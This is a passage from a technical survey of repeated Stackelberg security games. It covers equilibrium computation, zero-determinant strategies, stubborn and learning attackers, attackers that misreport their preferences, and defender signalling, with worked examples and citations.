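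The second is that finding a Nash equilibrium in a general stochastic game is PPAD-complete, so researchers expect no fast algorithm for it. But results about Nash equilibria don't carry over to Stackelberg equilibria. *Open problem* (2026), a note on computing equilibria in simple security games, gives an example where the Nash equilibrium is harder to compute and one where the Stackelberg equilibrium seems to be. In an ordinary two-player game, the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. In a structured security game with several attacker types, computing the best commitment is NP-hard, while the note reports an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium that seems fast, though there is no proof that it always is. The note credits ChatGPT-6 Astra with observing that the Nash equilibria of generic games of this kind appear to be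 interchangeable, so the defender wouldn't need to know which one the attacker has in mind.

A closer result comes from Letchford and colleagues, who prove that finding a leader's best commitment in a discounted stochastic game is NP-hard if the leader remembers only a fixed number of steps. They encode a logic puzzle as a game with one state for each clause and each variable. A leader that reaches a variable's state has forgotten which clause led there, so it has to give the variable the same value every time. The proof needs many states with different actions and payoffs, so it doesn't apply to a repeated security game, where every round has the same actions and payoffs. Neither argument shows that the memory-one SSE is hard to compute, though it may well be.

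Removing the limit on memory makes the problem easier for repeated games. Zuo and Tang solve their linear program for the leader's best machine either by listing the corners of a convex hull or by randomization. In a security game, the hull has at most 2K corners, one for each covered or uncovered payoff pair. The frequencies must add up to 1, and the attacker must get at least w. Because the program needs only these two constraints, the best plan mixes at most two outcomes. Once the defender knows w, it can find that plan by checking about 2K² pairs. In Game A, this gives the three-round cycle described earlier.

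### Playing the single-round SSE every round

A defender with no confidence in long-term threats can use the single-round SSE. In 2009, Kiekintveld and colleagues timed methods for computing it on a computer with 2 GB of memory. With 20 targets and 5 guards, DOBSS, an earlier general-purpose solver, took 4.68 minutes and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. With 3,000 targets and 25 guards, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took a few seconds. In a single trial, ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in 1.51 hours.

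The methods also worked on more realistic problems. For a week of flights with about 85,000 possible assignments of air marshals, DOBSS ran out of memory after 435.6 seconds, while a version of ERASER that handles schedules took 1.57 seconds. This test used real flights but hypothetical payoffs.

| Commitment with one guard | Approximate computation | Payoff in a standard game |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round SSE, repeated | K² | single-round value |
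| ZD strategy, 2026 algorithm | K³ | at most the maxmin value |
| Memory-one SSE, mixed-integer program | up to 2^(K³) by the paper's count | at least the single-round value |
| Cycle with a permanent threat | K² | highest of any commitment |

With 100 targets, the fixed mixture also has only 100 probabilities, while a memory-one strategy has a million. The defender doesn't need to know where the last attack fell, so a missed or misreported attack doesn't affect the mixture.

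The case for ZD strategies is stronger in non-standard games. In Game C, the defender earns 1/3 by repeating the single-round SSE and 2 by using a ZD strategy. But with two targets there are only 16 attacker plans to consider, so the exact method is easy to use too. The defender can also earn 2 with a simple threat, guarding target 1 until the attacker goes elsewhere and then switching permanently to its SSE mixture. The ZD strategy's advantage over this threat is that it lets the attacker return to target 1 after leaving. The computational saving would matter most with many targets, but with five or more there is usually no linear relation to enforce.

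### Games where the SSE is still hard

*GUARD* (2025), which builds realistic games for testing algorithms, confirms that the linear programs described earlier are enough when each guard covers one target. Schedules, several attacker types and attacks that unfold over time can make the problem harder, and much recent research deals with these cases.

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* covers attacks that unfold over time. Exact methods take time at least proportional to the number of possible sequences of moves, which is too large for a city. The paper's algorithm, S2D2, instead finds an approximate SSE, with a bound on the error if the map meets certain conditions. A separate algorithm checks whether a map meets them.

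A defender can also learn from experience. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), the leader looks for a local equilibrium, a commitment that no nearby commitment improves on. In general, such a commitment can be much worse than the best one. But in security games without certain coincidences in the payoffs, every local equilibrium has the same value as the SSE, so a defender who improves its mixture in small steps won't get stuck at a lower payoff.

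The attacker's type may also change from round to round. In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026), the defender chooses a mixture each round before learning which type it faces. It knows every type's payoffs but not the order in which the types will appear. The algorithm counts how often each type has appeared, adds a small random number to each frequency, and uses DOBSS to find the best mixture against the adjusted frequencies. The random numbers stop an adversary from predicting the mixture and sending the type that does best against it. In one test with a sequence designed to exploit predictable defenders, the defender's shortfall grew at a steady rate when the same method was used without random numbers.

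Regret measures the defender's total shortfall compared with the best fixed mixture in hindsight. Chen and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and five attacker types, their bound limits expected regret to an average of at most 0.13 per round over 10,000 rounds. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of types, and a game with 45 targets and 45 types took about 600 seconds. An earlier method, which lists every corner of the regions where the attackers' responses stay the same, takes time exponential in both the number of types and the number of targets.

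In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025) study a leader who has information that helps predict the follower's type, as would a port authority that knows the season or the cargo. They define a complexity measure that exactly determines the lowest regret any learning algorithm can achieve.

The error of the construction described earlier may grow exponentially with the number of actions. Collina and colleagues offer an alternative for games with a fixed, known number of rounds, T. Its error doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it falls only as 1/T^0.25 instead of 1/T, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds. They also prove that with three players, even approximating the leader's best payoff is NP-hard. A defender facing two independent attackers may therefore have good reason to accept an approximation, but the ZD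 strategies in the 2026 paper are for a single attacker.

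## When the attacker does not best-respond

The Stackelberg value caps the defender's payoff only if the attacker sees the whole commitment and best-responds to it. Against any other attacker, the defender may earn more or less than this value. If the attacker in Game A hits target 1 regardless of what the defender does, the defender earns −2 instead of 1/3 with the SSE mixture, but would earn 2 by always guarding target 1.

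### An attacker with a favourite target

In their 2023 paper on long-run averages, Cheng and colleagues call an attacker stubborn if it keeps attacking the same target, which they label target 1. A hacker who has found the weakest point in a system may see no reason to look further, and a drone with a limited view may not notice a better target. In each round, their boundedly rational attacker follows its best response with probability λ and attacks target 1 with probability 1 − λ. The best response is the plan that would be best for an attacker who always followed it, so it doesn't account for the stubborn rounds.

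By Theorem 3 of the paper, some ZD strategy earns the defender at least as much as the SSE strategy does against a purely stubborn attacker (λ = 0). This ZD strategy enforces the line through the two outcomes in which the guard is at target 1. In Game A, that line is 4u_d + 3u_a = 5. On this line, B is zero whenever the guard is at target 1, so a guard who arrives there never leaves. From then on, the defender gets its covered payoff at target 1 in every round, and no strategy can earn more from attacks on that target.

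The gain comes from guarding the attacker's favourite target, target 1. A defender who simply posts the guard there does just as well without enforcing the linear relation, and needs no memory or estimate of the attacker's payoffs.

The comparison for other values of λ is easy to work out in Game A. A best-responding attacker hits target 2 both when the guard stays at target 1 and, with ties in the defender's favour, when the defender uses the SSE mixture. The defender's average payoffs are

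- guard always at target 1, or the ZD strategy: 2(1 − λ) − λ = 2 − 3λ
- SSE mixture: −2(1 − λ) + λ/3 = −2 + 7λ/3.

| λ | Guard at target 1, or ZD strategy | SSE mixture | Maxmin mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | −1.42 | −0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.25 |
| 3/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.25 |

The two payoffs cross at λ = 3/4, where both equal the maxmin value. There the attacker hits target 1 in a quarter of the rounds, which is the punishing mixture from earlier, so the defender's payoff is the same wherever the guard stands.

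No other fixed mixture beats the better of these two. If the defender guards target 1 with probability c of at least 1/3, it earns λ(1 − 2c) + (1 − λ)(−4 + 6c). The derivative with respect to c is 6 − 8λ, so the best choice in this range is c = 1 when λ is below 3/4 and c = 1/3 when it is above. With c below 1/3, every attack falls on target 1 and the defender earns less than −2. A defender who knows nothing about λ might still prefer the maxmin mixture, which earns −1/4 in every row of the table.

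The defender also has to know which target is the favourite. If it is target 2, the SSE mixture earns 1/3 at every λ, because the attacker hits target 2 whether acting from habit or best-responding. Always guarding target 2 earns 1 − 5λ, which is better only if λ < 2/15. A defender who wrongly took target 1 to be the favourite and always guarded it would get −1.

In Game C, unlike in Game A, enforcing the linear relation helps the defender. The upward-sloping ZD strategy from the earlier section makes the attacker's habitual target, target 1, its best response too, so the defender earns 2 at every λ. With a permanent guard at target 1, the defender earns only 2 − 3λ, as in Game A.

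### The theorems for mixed attackers

Theorems 4 and 5 extend the comparison to λ between 0 and 1. By Theorem 5, some ZD strategy earns at least as much as the SSE strategy over a range of λ that includes 0. Theorem 4 gives an upper bound on the defender's loss from using a ZD strategy over a range that includes 1, and this bound is zero in games like Game C.

A fourth-degree inequality in λ defines each range. The attacker's probabilities appear in two columns of each of Press and Dyson's determinants, so each determinant is quadratic in λ. Comparing the two strategies requires multiplying determinants, so the inequality has degree four. Cheng and colleagues replace all the terms that mix habit with best response with a single bound proportional to λ(1 − λ). This bound is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the theorems are most useful near those values and may not settle the cases in between.

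Theorem 5 probably has its indices in the wrong order. As printed, its line in Game A would be 4u_d + 3u_a = −13, which the defender can't enforce, and its proof relies on the payoffs from Theorem 3's line. Both proofs also set a determinant to 1, although it depends on how fast the guard moves, so the exact ends of the ranges are doubtful.

### Experiments with stubborn attackers

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on a two-target problem in moving target defence, with costs for moving the protection and for attacking. The ZD strategy always earned more than the SSE strategy when λ was below 0.21 and always earned less when λ was above 0.78.

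In a second set of trials, the attacker had to work out a response from the record of past actions alone. One version used fictitious play, in which the attacker counts how often the defender has guarded each target after each outcome and best-responds to those frequencies. The other used Q-learning, in which the attacker keeps a running estimate of how much each target is worth after each outcome and favours the one with the highest estimate. The ZD strategy had the higher average when λ was 0.1 or 0.2, and the SSE strategy did when λ was 0.8 or 0.9. Cheng and colleagues consider the ZD strategy's loss at those higher values small enough to tolerate.

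The SSE strategy was the only baseline. Unless the attacker prefers to meet the guard at target 1, Theorems 3 to 5 all lead to the line through the two outcomes in which the guard is at target 1, so the guard eventually stays there permanently. A guard posted permanently at the favourite target would have been a more informative baseline, and should match the ZD strategy in the long run at low λ.

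In the 2026 paper's crowdsourcing experiment, Cheng and colleagues instead vary the opponent over time, with the worker switching between honest and malicious every 50, 20 or 10 rounds. When the worker started out honest, the requester's average payoff fluctuated less with the ZD strategy than with the SSE strategy. When the worker started out malicious, the average payoff was higher with the ZD strategy. They attribute this advantage to the requester's ability to enforce a linear relation.

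That explanation doesn't fit the payoffs. When a task goes unchecked, the requester's payoff is the same whichever task it is, but the malicious worker's payoff depends on the extra benefit from diverting effort. With four or more tasks, any line the requester could enforce would pass through two such payoff pairs, so it would be vertical. This is impossible if checking a task always helps the requester, as the paper assumes. The requester therefore can't enforce any relation against the malicious worker unless some of the extra benefits are equal.

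The order of the two types also shouldn't affect the long-run average, because each type is present half the time. If the ZD strategy has an advantage only when the malicious worker starts, that advantage comes from the early rounds.

### Attackers that learn

An attacker that can't see the commitment may still learn from the results of its attacks. Researchers often model this with a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that the attacker's average payoff is eventually almost as high as what the best single target would have earned in hindsight. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can bring its average payoff as close as it likes to its single-round Stackelberg value against any such learner. The leader shifts its SSE mixture slightly, so that the intended reply is strictly best. Every other reply then adds a fixed amount to the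 learner's regret, so the learner can choose those replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated actions, meaning actions that some mixture of the others always matches or beats. The earlier three-target game in which the defender couldn't break the tie violates this assumption, because attacking the third target never gives the attacker a higher expected payoff than choosing between the first two by coin toss.

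Whether the defender can earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learning attacker depends on which kind of regret the attacker avoids. An attacker has no swap regret if, for each target, it could not have gained noticeably by switching to another target in all the rounds when it attacked that one. Deng and colleagues prove that a defender facing such an attacker can't do noticeably better than the Stackelberg value. In the rounds when the attacker hit a given target t, t was close to a best response to the defender's average mixture over those rounds, so the defender can't have averaged noticeably more than the Stackelberg value in them. This is true for every target, and therefore across all rounds.

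With only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. Any no-regret attacker in Game A therefore holds the defender to a payoff of 1/3, even if the defender has unlimited memory. The cycle that earned the defender 1 against a patient attacker doesn't work here, because a no-regret learner compares targets by the payoffs they would have given against the guard's actual positions. It ignores the punishment that a different choice would have brought.

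With three actions, the leader can sometimes earn much more. Deng and colleagues give an example with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the leader averages about 1 against a mean-based learner, which nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights.

The same thing can happen in a security game, although their example isn't one. Suppose the attacker gets 1 for avoiding the guard and 0 otherwise, and the defender's payoffs are as follows.

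| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered / uncovered | 2 / −1 | 8 / −4 | 0 / −9 |

A best-responding attacker hits the least-covered target, whose coverage is at most 1/3. The defender then gets at most 0 at targets 1 and 2, and −6 at target 3, so the single-round Stackelberg value is 0. Against a mean-based attacker, the defender can proceed in two stages.

1. For the first third of the rounds, it keeps the guard at target 3. Targets 1 and 2 both look attractive to the attacker, and the defender can steer it to target 1 by guarding target 2 once in a while. The defender gets about −1 a round.
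2. For the rest, it divides the guard almost equally between targets 1 and 2, with slightly more at target 1. The attacker moves to target 2, where the defender averages (8 − 4)/2 = 2.

The overall average is close to (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Target 3 is open throughout the second stage, but its total starts so far behind that it catches up only at the end. By then the attacker has earned about two thirds of a point per round, as much as it would have earned by always attacking any one target, so it has almost no regret. But it has swap regret, since in the second stage it could have earned 1 per round at target 3 instead of 1/2 at target 2. All three totals are roughly level at the end of the second stage, so the defender can start again.

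*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to keep a leader from earning much more than the Stackelberg value. If an algorithm can have swap regret R, there is a game in which a leader earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. The construction gives the leader 2^N actions when the learner has N, but a defender with one guard has only as many positions as there are targets. The result therefore doesn't show that every algorithm with high swap regret is exploitable in a security game.

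A learning attacker can also take a long time to limit the leader to the Stackelberg value. In an example from *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), that value is 0, but the leader can earn r/ε a round while the learner's average regret r is no larger than a small constant ε. With ε = 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the leader earn 0.5 a round. According to the same paper, games with several possible player types require a stronger condition than no swap regret, which matters for defenders who face several types of attacker.

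Finding the best way to exploit a learner is hard in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within some fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the leader can randomize. They encode a graph problem in which the leader must "activate" a vertex before "harvesting" it for a reward, and incompatible choices limit the harvest. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so fast methods may still exist when there are few targets. In zero-sum games, the leader can respond to the learner's current mixture each round and lose no more than the learner's own regret.

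A defender who knew the attacker's learning algorithm could try to exploit it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a leader who receives advice about the learner's algorithm, and uses the Stackelberg strategy as the robust benchmark. The slightly adjusted SSE mixture seems sensible for a defender without reliable advice, because it works against every no-regret attacker when no target is weakly dominated.

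These guarantees weaken with more than one attacker. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the leader earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The leader can still secure a related value, defined by letting the learners play a correlated equilibrium after they see its strategy. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that several learners may be exploitable even if none has swap regret. They can protect themselves jointly without sharing random numbers, but the method computes a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that a fast alternative is unlikely to exist.

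### Attackers that fake their preferences

A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try a series of commitments and infer the payoffs from the attacker's responses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* how an attacker can exploit this by responding as though it had different payoffs.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 from an unguarded attack on either and nothing from a guarded one. The attacker gets 3 from A or 1 from B if the target is unguarded, and 0 if it is guarded. If the attacker responds truthfully, the defender guards A three quarters of the time, and an attack on A gives the defender −1/4 and the attacker 3/4 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A, but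 now gets 3/2 on average, and the defender gets −1/2.

The faked payoffs make the game look zero-sum, so the defender plays its maxmin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play a maxmin strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, every optimal lie has this effect. The defender then gains nothing from what it has learned, since its maxmin strategy doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs.

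The same lie works in Game A. An attacker that pretends its payoffs are the negatives of the defender's leads the defender to choose c = 5/8. It then hits target 2 and gets 3/2 instead of 1/3, while the defender gets −1/4. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker has to keep up the pretence afterward. In Game A this requirement doesn't lower the attacker's payoff, because an attacker with the pretended payoffs would be indifferent between the two targets.

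The defender can remove the incentive to lie by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. In Game A, it could guard target 1 slightly less than 5/8 of the time whenever the attacker's payoffs appear to be the negatives of the defender's. To keep up the lie, the attacker would then have to attack target 1, where its true payoff is about −1/4, less than the 1/3 it gets by responding truthfully.

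Gan and colleagues call such a rule a policy. They compare what the defender gets from each type of attacker with what it would have got had that attacker been truthful, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case ratio. They don't rank policies by the lowest payoff guaranteed, because no policy can earn the defender more than the maxmin value against an attacker whose interests are opposed to its own. They also offer a simpler rule, based on the quantal response model, for when the defender can't list the possible types. In that model, people usually but not always choose the better option. In randomly generated games, both methods earned the defender significantly more than ignoring the manipulation did.

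### Secrets and signals

The defender may also control what the attacker sees. Suppose the attacker in Game A hits target 2, believing that the defender is using the SSE mixture. A defender who secretly kept the guard there would get 1 instead of 1/3. The gain lasts only until the attacker notices that target 2 is always guarded. An attacker who suspected a trick from the start would ignore the announced mixture, and the players would play the Nash equilibrium, where the defender gets −1/4. Secrecy can therefore raise the defender's payoff above the single-round Stackelberg value or remove the benefit of commitment, depending on what the attacker believes.

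Signals can help even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender uses them. In a variant of Game A, catching an attack on target 2 is worth 0 to the defender instead of 1, and the attacker can call off an attack at the last moment, which gives both players 0. The SSE mixture is still c = 1/3. The attacker expects 1/3 from target 2, so it goes ahead with the attack, and the defender gets −1/3.

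Suppose the defender also commits to a rule for warning the attacker once it has arrived at target 2. The defender always warns when the guard is there, which is two thirds of the time, and bluffs in two thirds of the remaining cases. One warning in four is then a bluff. An attacker who attacks despite a warning expects −3/4 + 3/4 = 0, the same as from withdrawing, so it withdraws if ties are broken in the defender's favour. It attacks only when there is no warning, which happens in one round out of nine, so the defender's average loss falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The attacker still averages 3/9 = 1/3, so it has no reason to switch to target 1.

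In the original Game A, the same warnings would lower the defender's payoff from 1/3 to −1/9, because they would deter attacks that the defender profits from catching.
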